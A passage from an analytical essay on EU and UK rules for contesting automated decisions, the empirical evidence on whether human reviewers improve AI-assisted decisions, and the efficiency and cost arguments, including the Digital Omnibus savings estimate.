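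According to figures the Commission gave in early 2026, people had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the internal complaint systems since 2024, and platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. A complaint therefore has a reasonable chance of success, but these percentages don't show how often platforms are wrong in general, since people who think a removal was fair rarely complain.

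Katja's rights over her video are clearer than her rights over the loan. One reason is that a platform loses almost nothing by restoring a video, while a bank that reverses a refusal risks losing 5,000 euros. This is a good argument against letting an outside body force the bank to lend, but not for leaving the bank's review without a deadline.

### The 2022 recommendations and the law now

The legislators adopted some of Fanni and colleagues' recommendations in the AI Act and some in other laws.

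| Recommendation in 2022 | Outcome | Law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Adopted | The AI Act has required this of chatbots since August 2026, unless it is obvious. The duty to tell people about high-risk systems used in decisions on them starts in December 2027. |
| Explain the criteria, reasoning and training data behind a decision | Partly adopted | The GDPR and Article 86 require explanations, but neither expressly entitles people to details of the training data. |
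| Let people contact a human who can tell them more | Partly adopted | The GDPR and the credit rules provide for this in some cases. The AI Act does not. |
| Notify people that they can contest a decision | Partly adopted | Lenders and online platforms must do this. No general rule covers all AI decisions. |
| Create a right in the AI Act to contest and correct AI decisions | Not adopted | People have to rely on other laws, which cover particular kinds of decision. |
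| Provide an effective complaints procedure with remedies | Partly adopted | Article 85 allows complaints to an authority but gives the complainant no remedy. |
| Make redress quick | Partly adopted | Outside bodies have deadlines for disputes with platforms. The EU credit rules set none for a lender's review. |
| Build contestation into AI systems by design | Not adopted | Article 14 requires controls for the overseer, not for the affected person. |
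| Put a standard procedure in the article on "formal non-compliance" | Not adopted | That article deals with missing markings and paperwork. |
| Have a body check organisations' redress policies and act as a contact point | Partly adopted | Authorities receive complaints, but the AI Act doesn't require them to audit redress policies in general. |

The legislators were more willing to inform people than to let them change a result. They had some reason to avoid a single procedure for all AI, since a bad film recommendation, for example, does not need a formal appeal. Separate laws can also set rules that suit each kind of decision, but this approach leaves gaps where no such law exists. Katja can ask for a review even if a bank employee took part in refusing her. Ines has no equivalent right against an employer, because the EU has not passed a similar law for hiring.

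### The gaps a British committee found

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found similar problems in the UK, which has no AI Act. The committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It concluded in September that the law is "patchy and confused", so people harmed by AI will be unable to get redress. Many don't know that an organisation has used AI on them. The committee's examples include workers whom software flagged for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

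The committee wants a law that makes organisations disclose and explain their use of AI in decisions with significant effects. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it also recommends a single independent body where people could raise concerns. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that the government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a dedicated bill.

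On paper, EU law already requires much of the disclosure the committee asks for, but a single contact point would be new in the EU too. Katja has to deal with a bank, a credit bureau, a data protection authority, a market surveillance authority and possibly a court, and work out for herself what each can do. A contact point that could direct her to the bureau on the first day would save her more time than another right to an explanation.

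The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that AI developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot or prevent harm. Article 86 has a similar weakness, because the deployer has to explain the decision even if it knows little about the model. The academics in the Australian consultation had a better rule, that whoever can fix the problem should answer for it. In Katja's case, the bureau can correct the score and the bank can grant the loan, so both should have to answer.

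### Objections and replies

Companies object that explanations would expose their trade secrets. The Court of Justice answered this well in CK's case by requiring a company that claims secrecy to show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Delay remains a problem, because a company that knows its claim is weak can still make a customer go through extra proceedings over a contract worth 10 euros a month.

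Another objection is that people will game a system they understand. If Katja learns that frequent moves lower her score, she might stop reporting her new addresses. But some of the changes people make after an explanation are ones a lender should want, such as paying bills on time. The objection is strongest for fraud detection, where a thief could learn from a precise explanation which payments to avoid. It is weaker for ordinary credit, where SCHUFA already publishes its scoring rules.

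Explanations can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose Katja scored 52 points and needed 60. An extra 300 euros of monthly income would have added 8 points, removing the phone bill would have added 10, and living in a different postcode would have added 9. Any one of these would have got her the loan, so the bureau could truthfully cite any of them. If it mentions only her income, she will look for a better-paid job. If it mentions only the bill, she will send the receipt, and if it mentions only the postcode, she may suspect discrimination.

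The bureau thus has an incentive to choose the explanation that is least likely to lead to a complaint. The duty to explain the principles it actually applied gives some protection, because a bureau that left out two of the three main factors would hardly have fulfilled it. Regulators could go further and let applicants ask their own questions, such as what their score would have been if they lived two streets away.

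The most serious objection is that few people complain, and those who do tend to have more time, money and confidence. Even 165 million complaints are few beside the billions of moderation decisions that platforms make. Organisations should also look for harm themselves. Lyons and colleagues report that, in the Australian consultation, a forum run by the accounting firm KPMG argued that the burden of contesting decisions should not rest solely on victims.

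Collective complaints are a partial answer. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, as the Uber drivers in France did. A 2020 directive also lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including for breaches of the AI Act, to stop a practice or obtain redress. Groups can also notice patterns that individuals can't. Ines knows only that she didn't get an interview, but a union with two hundred rejected applicants might notice that nearly all of them had CVs in two columns.

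Such cases need money and an organisation willing to bring them, and a court can't easily determine which of the two hundred would have got the job. It would be simpler to require a deployer that finds a fault through one person's complaint to recheck everyone else the fault may have affected. Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 contains such a duty. With it, a complaint from Ines could make the company recheck the other 379 automatic rejections, including those of people who never thought to ask.

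## Whether human review improves decisions

A complaint from Ines would help her only if the person reviewing it could tell that the software had made a mistake. More generally, human control prevents or repairs wrongs only if reviewers find the wrong decisions and leave the correct ones alone. Experiments on routine checking mostly suggest that reviewers do this poorly, and that they do worst when the software is good. The experiments are much less informative about reviews that an affected person starts.

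### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias can make a reviewer miss a problem or act on a false result. Brandt, the benefits official, might overlook an incomplete file because the software gave no warning. He might also refuse Marta because the software reports that she earns too much, even though the payslip in front of him shows that she doesn't. Psychologists documented both errors decades ago. They also found that training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

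In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green compared such findings with what governments expect of their staff, based on 41 policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress officials' freedom to depart from the software, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies assume. London police officers overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

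American judges often departed from the risk scores that courts gave them, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An official who frequently overrides the software may therefore be independent but still oversee it poorly.

Green found a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, in the United States, where child welfare staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the software's errors. Green's review predates the widespread use of language models in offices, so its findings need checking against newer findings.

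*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a randomised crossover study from 2023 that is often cited as a measure of automation bias. In the study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans both with and without AI, so researchers could compare each clinician's results under the two conditions. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI help. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that the AI Act's oversight article anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it.

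The figure supports a weaker claim than that, because it is a share of errors, not of diagnoses. Suppose the clinicians had made 60 errors on their own and 22 with the AI, and 10 of those 22 came from accepting bad advice. Automation bias would again explain 45.5 per cent of the assisted errors, but patients would be far better off with the AI.

### People and AI together

Judging whether human review is worthwhile requires comparing the results of people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured all three. They expressed each of the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

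People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where participants chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing, this second gap was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same set-up for different tasks:

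| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software. If so, Brandt should review only the applications that he judges better than the software does. But offices usually buy software because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

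The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read new studies, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The AI alone now clearly outperformed people at decision tasks, and human review is hardest to justify on grounds of accuracy when AI outperforms people.

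These averages cover very different tasks, participants and measures, including speed and creative quality, and few of the experiments resemble work in a benefits office. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably missing.

Findings on explanations have changed. Green cited studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when its advice came with an explanation. This doesn't necessarily mean that explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that only persuades people to follow it will also improve their results.

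### Why accurate software is hard to check

Markus Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to human oversight. Psychologists use the theory to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. In oversight, the reviewer is trying to spot wrong outputs. The theory distinguishes between his ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones and his threshold, which is how suspicious he has to be before he acts.

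Suppose a share *p* of the software's decisions is wrong. A reviewer overturns a share *H* of the wrong decisions (hits) and a share *F* of the correct ones (false alarms). Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*H* × *p* > *F* × (1 − *p*), or equivalently *H* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

In the imaginary benefits office, reviewers corrected 10 of the software's 30 errors but also overturned 25 of its 970 correct decisions. They were about 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. To reduce the total number of errors, they needed to be more than 32 times as likely, because the software made so few. If it had got 80 applications wrong, the required ratio would have been 11.5, and the same reviewers would have slightly reduced the errors.

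Policies can change a reviewer's threshold for overriding the software or improve his ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones. If Brandt's manager tells him to be more suspicious, he will catch more wrong decisions but also overturn more correct ones. If the office shows him the original payslip beside the figure the software extracted, he will get better at telling which decisions are wrong. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really deciding. An office could respond by giving staff a quota of overrides, which would change their threshold without making them better at recognising wrong decisions.

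The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but an office does not have to. If reviewers look only at refusals, any new errors they make are undeserved payments. An office that considers a wrongful refusal five times as harmful as an undeserved payment could reasonably accept many more of the latter.

Decades of experiments support signal detection theory. Langer and colleagues apply it to AI oversight mainly as a framework for designing and interpreting studies, so their application doesn't by itself establish that any particular form of oversight works.

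### Professionals and discriminatory advice

The most relevant European experiment concerns discrimination in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran it at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

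The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

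Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with help from the fair AI, the generic AI or neither. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality. The generic AI had these effects even though the researchers had warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This casts doubt on whether a provider can satisfy the AI Act's requirement on automation bias with an on-screen warning.

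However, even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI influenced the professionals slightly, but enough to change which group was disadvantaged. Their own preferences for men or women, or for Italians or Germans, affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

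In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said that at work they saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. If Novak, the recruiter, thinks like them, he could notice that a ranking disadvantages women and still follow it because he believes his company wants him to.

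The experiment has limits. The job was simply adding up numbers, the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, and a few euros were at stake. They also chose between two people, whereas an overseer usually confirms or overturns a decision.

An American experiment found much stronger imitation. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers at the University of Washington had participants choose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants did this once without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the bias on their 2024 study of three common AI systems. HRD's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* quotes the researchers as saying that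 "participants mirrored the AI".

The candidates probably explain much of the difference. When four people are equally qualified, the AI's advice is nearly the only thing that separates them, so reviewers have little reason to reject it. The Italian and German professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and had their own views about how much these mattered. Advice may therefore do the most harm in close cases, where it is also hard to show that a decision was wrong.

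### Why Polish clerks rarely said no

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed the person at a computer, and the software gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the software put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

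Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling excluded many unemployed people from support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. They therefore had to rely mainly on the clerk to correct mistakes.

Clerks reportedly changed well under 1 per cent of the results. By itself, this figure proves little, because clerks would also leave results alone if the software were nearly always right. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found from interviews, documents and statistics that clerks were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they disliked it. Their reluctance stemmed partly from policy and from how the job centres worked, including electronic surveillance, management and working conditions.

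Some clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. A clerk might repeat a question in a way that led to a more useful answer. The override figures don't include such help, so clerks may have influenced more results than those figures show. This help is also a poor substitute for an appeal, because it depends on meeting a sympathetic clerk and leaves no reasons that anyone could examine later.

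*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on human oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A laboratory experiment can vary what appears on the screen, but it will usually miss the effect of a manager who makes clerks justify every override. Poland's experience suggests that such a manager can affect oversight as much as automation bias does.

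### What providers and deployers rely on

Organisations nevertheless have a lot of faith in human oversight. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, with examples from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

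Interviewees relied strongly on human oversight to reduce risks in general. They mentioned instructions and training, including video demonstrations, as ways to make it work. Some had more specific ideas, such as flagging doubtful results for manual review, or letting the system produce more false positives so that staff would get used to disagreeing with it. In most cases, FRA could not establish why an organisation had chosen a measure, how well it worked or whether anyone had tested it. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way.

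The 38 people interviewed can't represent all of Europe, and the interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, when many organisations were still waiting for guidance on the AI Act. But the interviewees build, use or study sensitive systems, so if they rarely know whether oversight works, people at other organisations are unlikely to know more.

### Who takes the blame

One measure on FRA's list was to tell staff clearly that they have final responsibility. This might make them more careful, but it also means they can be blamed instead of the provider or management.

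The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. If a newspaper reported that Marta had wrongly lost her housing support, the city could truthfully say that Brandt had confirmed the refusal, and might not mention that it had given him one minute per file.

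Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it.

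The officers investigated badly and deserve some of the blame, but punishing them did not address the decision to use a system that was nearly always wrong. Green argues more broadly that oversight rules let an organisation take credit for the software's precision when things go well and blame an employee when they don't. An affected person then gets an apology for one official's mistake, while the system keeps producing similar mistakes.

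### The humanwashing critique

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what the human does. The term is modelled on "greenwashing".

They trace the image of a loop to the remote control of machines. A sensor sends information to a controller, which sends an instruction back to the machine, and a person can join that circuit. Software that ranks job applicants has no such circuit, because the decision doesn't normally return to the places the data came from. In everyday English, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A company can therefore say that Novak is in the loop and let listeners assume he controls the result.

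Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human is supposed to have on the decision and whether there is evidence of that effect. If there is none, they regard the phrase "human in the loop" as humanwashing. The test is useful for assessing marketing claims, although their paper contains no new data on how often companies would fail it. Precise definitions can also make the phrase meaningful. Baum and Laux, for example, distinguish between approving a decision and being able to redirect it.

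They go too far in inferring from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The losses in that analysis are relative to the AI working alone. In one case, spotting fake hotel reviews, adding a person made the AI's results worse, but people with AI still got 69 per cent right, compared with 55 per cent on their own. As models improve, reviewed decisions can become more accurate even if they remain less accurate than the AI's decisions alone.

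### Oversight with better conditions

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from giving people an impossible job. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough causal power to change what the system does, suitable access to the relevant information, enough self-control (which she may lack when exhausted) to act on her judgment, and intentions that fit the role.

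The conditions explain the evidence quite well. American judges could depart from risk scores, but that power alone didn't make their departures good. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but many had preferences of their own, and those interviewed put their employer first. Polish clerks had doubts and some power, but their offices discouraged them from using it. With one minute per file, Brandt lacks the information and probably the energy.

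Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He would build distrust into the institutions around them by requiring justifications, collective decisions, limited terms of office, transparency and accountability before a court. In Marta's city, two officials might have to give written reasons for a refusal, and a separate body might check a sample of their work. This would also make it harder to blame everything on Brandt.

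Neither Sterz's set of conditions nor Laux's institutional design seems to have had a test as a whole. Researchers have tested two narrower ideas:

- Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion improved results in experiments that Green cites. It also takes longer, because the person has to do the work first.
- Giving people and AI separate parts of a task is promising but uncertain. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments of this kind, with a small average gain that could have been chance. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because such experiments may differ in other ways too.

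Baum and colleagues propose setting rules before an AI agent acts, partly because they consider checking a system's actions as they happen "empirically fragile", even for simpler systems. Their proposal remains largely theoretical.

Regulators have to give advice before the research is complete. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* draws on scientific literature, court decisions and staff experience. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making*, published the same year, calls for operators with the necessary expertise. That is sensible, but expertise in the subject may not be enough, since the American judges had plenty of expertise in judging.

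Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require evidence that includes tests of how members of the public use it and then how officials do. The agency would publish the results for democratic approval and afterwards keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities. He would leave most of a decision to software when the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, such as checking an income against a limit. He would have officials decide without the software when it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

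An office could also test its overseers continuously by slipping files with known errors into their normal work. Airport security does this with baggage screeners, who sometimes see a computer-generated weapon in the X-ray image of a harmless suitcase. Using the planted files and a sample of correct decisions, the office could make its own estimates of how often overseers catch errors and how often they object to correct decisions. Brandt's manager could then see whether one minute per file is enough.

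### Reviews that affected people start

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals had the same information about applicants as the generic AI. A reviewer in that position can improve on the software's decision only by interpreting the data better, which is increasingly difficult. But when Ines requests a review, she can explain that her CV has two columns, which gives the reviewer information the software lacks and a specific error to look for.

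Human review is more likely to reduce errors when it covers only contested decisions, provided people contest wrong decisions more often than correct ones. If 3 per cent of all decisions are wrong and a reviewer checks all of them, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 32 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. If the reviewer checks only contested decisions, and 30 per cent of those are wrong, the required ratio falls to about 2.3, which even a fairly mediocre reviewer could achieve.

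The 30 per cent figure is an assumption. Online platforms have reversed about that share of the moderation decisions that users challenged through their complaint systems, but a reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. Appeals against credit or benefit refusals may also attract more people with weak cases than moderation complaints do, because the applicants have money to gain.

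To find out how many wrong refusals go uncontested, an office could have its reviewers check a random sample of unchallenged refusals, after asking those applicants whether they had anything to add. If many were wrong, the office would know that it could not rely on complaints alone to find errors.

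## Efficiency and individual autonomy

Explanations, hearings, appeals and checks on a sample of unchallenged refusals all take staff time. If an office spends an hour on one applicant, others wait longer or taxpayers pay more. Defenders of automation argue that active human agency is often not worth the delay and expense. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by efficiency and who benefits from it.

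### Who gains from efficiency

People use "efficiency" to mean lower cost, speed, consistency or accuracy, and these benefit different people. If Marta's city halves the cost of handling housing applications, it saves money, but applicants benefit only if the city spends the savings on them. Speed helps eligible people get support sooner, but those whom the software wrongly refuses only get their refusal sooner. Consistency protects applicants from an official like Weber, who disliked foreign surnames, but if software consistently applies a faulty rule, it wrongs everyone the rule covers. Greater accuracy helps nearly everyone, apart from people who would have profited from a mistake.

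The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) includes a typical success story, which a data-sharing company gave the Commission that year. The company reported that a French bank had automated 75 per cent of its consumer loan processes and cut credit checks from five days to six minutes. Faster checks would help Katja, who wanted to buy a car before somebody else did. But the company sells the service, and its example leaves out how many applicants the bank wrongly refused before and after the change.

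### When waiting is the harm

Slow decisions can violate rights too, and this is a much stronger argument for automation than saving money. The Charter recognises a right to social and housing assistance for people without enough money and a right of access to health care. The right to good administration includes having one's affairs handled within a reasonable time. A mother who is entitled to housing support but waits eight weeks for it may lose her flat in the meantime, even if an official reads her file carefully and reaches the correct decision.

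Suppose 10,000 people apply for support, 6,000 of them are eligible, and officials take eight weeks to decide each application. The eligible applicants wait a total of 48,000 weeks. Software could decide all the applications on the first day. Even if it wrongly refused 300 eligible people and each needed 30 weeks to get the mistake corrected, they would wait only 9,000 weeks in total. This comparison favours the officials by assuming they would have made no mistakes. However, with software, those 300 people would bear all of the waiting, and any who didn't complain might never get the money.

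Medical diagnosis is an even better case for automation. A patient whose scan lies unread for six weeks may lose her chance of effective treatment. If software can read the scan overnight at least as accurately as a radiologist, making her wait for the radiologist does not protect anyone. She still decides on treatment with her doctor, which is where her autonomy matters most. The hospital also wants an accurate diagnosis as much as she does, whereas a benefits office saves money whenever it wrongly refuses a claim.

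Both examples support automatic approvals more than automatic refusals. An office could let software approve clear cases and leave every possible refusal to an official, as in the Commission's 2020 example, where only a human may reject a social security application. Most eligible people would get their money at once, and officials would have fewer files to read. This would save less money than full automation, and people with complicated cases would still have to wait.

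### The 5 billion euro estimate

The European Commission's economic case for the Digital Omnibus is mostly about compliance costs. According to its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the package could save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029 and let them spend more time on innovation and growth. The figure comes from the staff working document, which also estimates savings of up to 1 billion euros for public authorities.

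The total for businesses consists of about 1.34 billion euros a year for three years, plus 1.04 billion in one-off savings. In its questions and answers on the package, the European Commission describes the entire amount as "one-off savings", although nearly four-fifths of it recurs every year. Four measures account for almost all of it:

| Measure | Estimated saving for businesses by 2029 |
|---|---|
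| Fewer cookie banners | 2.46 billion euros |
| Lighter rules for custom-made data processing services, such as cloud services | 1.02 billion |
| No duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI | 0.67 billion |
| A later start for the high-risk AI rules | up to 0.61 billion |
| Everything else | up to 0.29 billion |

Nearly half of the estimated savings would come from removing cookie banners. The Commission's staff assumed that Europe has 10 million active websites, that 41 per cent of them show a banner, and that half of these would no longer need one. They put the cost of a banner at 400 euros a year, partly by adjusting a 2014 estimate for inflation. Small businesses in a Commission survey reported costs from 100 to 2,000 euros. If the true average were 200 euros, the estimated savings would fall by 1.23 billion euros.

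The estimate of 5 billion euros includes nothing for the proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR. The staff wrote that they had no precise figures to support the savings they expected from the GDPR amendments. In support of changing Article 22, they argued that doubts about its current wording had kept some organisations from automating decisions. This may well be true, but the estimate does not measure the cost of human review. It mostly reflects the cost of cookie banners, so it is not evidence that human review is expensive.

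Parts of the estimate are also out of date. The staff assumed that the measures would apply from early 2027, but according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Parliament isn't expected to settle its position on the data part until February. Each year of delay reduces the total for 2029 by roughly 900 million euros. The AI part is already law, but legislators kept a softer duty on employees' knowledge, so companies will probably save less on training than the staff expected. The total also counts three years of savings from postponing the high-risk rules, but they are postponed by only 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products.

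The headline figure covers only savings for businesses and leaves out ordinary people's time. The staff estimated that Europeans spend 334 million hours a year dealing with cookie banners, which would be a good argument for the reform.

### Whether regulation holds back innovation

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission's working document for estimating the savings from the amendments but not their costs, such as the cost of adapting to new rules or of enforcing weaker ones. For example, the Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register AI systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It expected this to save 148,500 euros a year across the EU, or about 100 euros per company. Without registration, authorities might easily spend more than that finding these systems.

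The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, also doubts that European companies would gain most from looser rules. Large American firms dominate many digital markets and have the lawyers to exploit any ambiguity. These are good reasons to distrust the 5 billion euros as a measure of the package's overall value, but they do not show that this value is negative, since nobody has estimated the costs properly.

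Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, make the bolder claim that good regulation is the foundation of innovation. Two of the four work for online marketplace companies, so this is not only a campaigners' view. In aviation, one of their examples, the risk of a fatal crash in the United States and Canada in 1959 was about 1 in 25,000 per flight. In recent years it has been about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU. They credit the improvement to increasingly strict safety rules, which they say made people confident enough to fly. They also cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led the United States to require rigorous clinical trials.

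Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also made flying safer, so regulation explains only part of the improvement. More importantly, aviation rules protect passengers without giving them any say. A passenger benefits from an inspected aircraft but cannot contest the pilot's choice of altitude. The comparison therefore supports testing and supervision of AI much more than a right to challenge a decision. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* also wrongly links the SyRI judgment to the Dutch government's resignation. The government resigned in 2021 over a different scandal, in which the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

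An annex to the Commission's own working document contains some of the best evidence for the critics. A consumer organisation told the Commission about a European Investment Bank study in which companies' greatest obstacle was a lack of skilled workers, followed by energy costs, with regulation only fourth. At a separate meeting on the GDPR, businesses warned that reopening the whole law could create uncertainty because they had already invested in complying with it, though some wanted targeted changes.

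### Checking every decision or answering complaints

How an office organises human review can matter more than how much it spends on that review. For example, a benefits office's software might have refused 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly.

Officials could review each refusal for two minutes, which would take 333 hours in total. If they corrected 40 per cent of the wrongful refusals, they would help 200 people. If they also overturned 2 per cent of the correct refusals, they would grant support to 190 people who aren't entitled to it. Together, these changes would reduce the number of errors from 500 to 490.

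Alternatively, it could review refusals only on request. Suppose 150 of the 500 wrongly refused people complain, and 190 of those rightly refused. At 30 minutes per complaint, the reviews take 170 hours. If 80 per cent of the justified complaints and 5 per cent of the unjustified ones succeed, about 390 errors remain.

| | No review | Review of every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
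| Staff time | 0 hours | 333 hours | 170 hours |
| Wrongful refusals left | 500 | 300 | 380 |
| Undeserved payments | 0 | 190 | about 10 |
| All errors | 500 | 490 | about 390 |

Reviewing decisions only on request takes half the time of reviewing them all and leaves 100 fewer errors. The total is lower only because review on request avoids about 180 undeserved payments. It leaves 80 more people wrongly refused, and 350 of the 380 people wrongly refused never complained. An office that considers a wrongful refusal more than about 2.3 times as bad as an undeserved payment should therefore prefer to review everything.

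The ranking by total errors depends on how many people complain. With the other assumptions unchanged, review on request does worse than full review if fewer than 25 of the 500 wrongly refused people (5 per cent) complain. A rate that low is quite possible if the refusal letter doesn't mention a right to complain, or if many applicants are ill or can't read its language.

Complaints also take applicants' time. If each of the 340 complainants spends two hours collecting documents and writing to the office, that is 680 hours in total. The procedure that saves the office 163 hours would then take more time overall than checking every refusal.

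The office could use the hours it saves to help more people complain. Suppose clearer letters and help with forms bring in complaints from another 150 people who were wrongly refused and 150 who were correctly refused. The office would then spend 320 hours on complaints and end up with 277 errors, including 260 wrongful refusals. It would do better than full review on both counts, but the 13 hours left for providing the help are unlikely to be enough.

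### Three views of the trade-off

Some people hold that rights set limits which efficiency cannot override. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because they defeat ordinary arguments about what would benefit society overall. The comparison suits automated decisions in which thousands of people each gain a little from cheaper administration while a few lose their housing support. Adding up these gains and losses will often favour the savings, so a right that depended on the total would fail those few people when they need it. It would also shrink every year as software got cheaper and human hearings became more expensive by comparison, even if no one voted to reduce it.

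This view is hard to apply because rights can be at stake on both sides. The mother who waits eight weeks for housing support has rights as well, so an office that accepts that efficiency cannot override rights still has to decide whether to help her faster or give Marta a longer hearing. The view is most plausible as a demand that every affected person get a minimum, such as reasons for the decision and one effective review.

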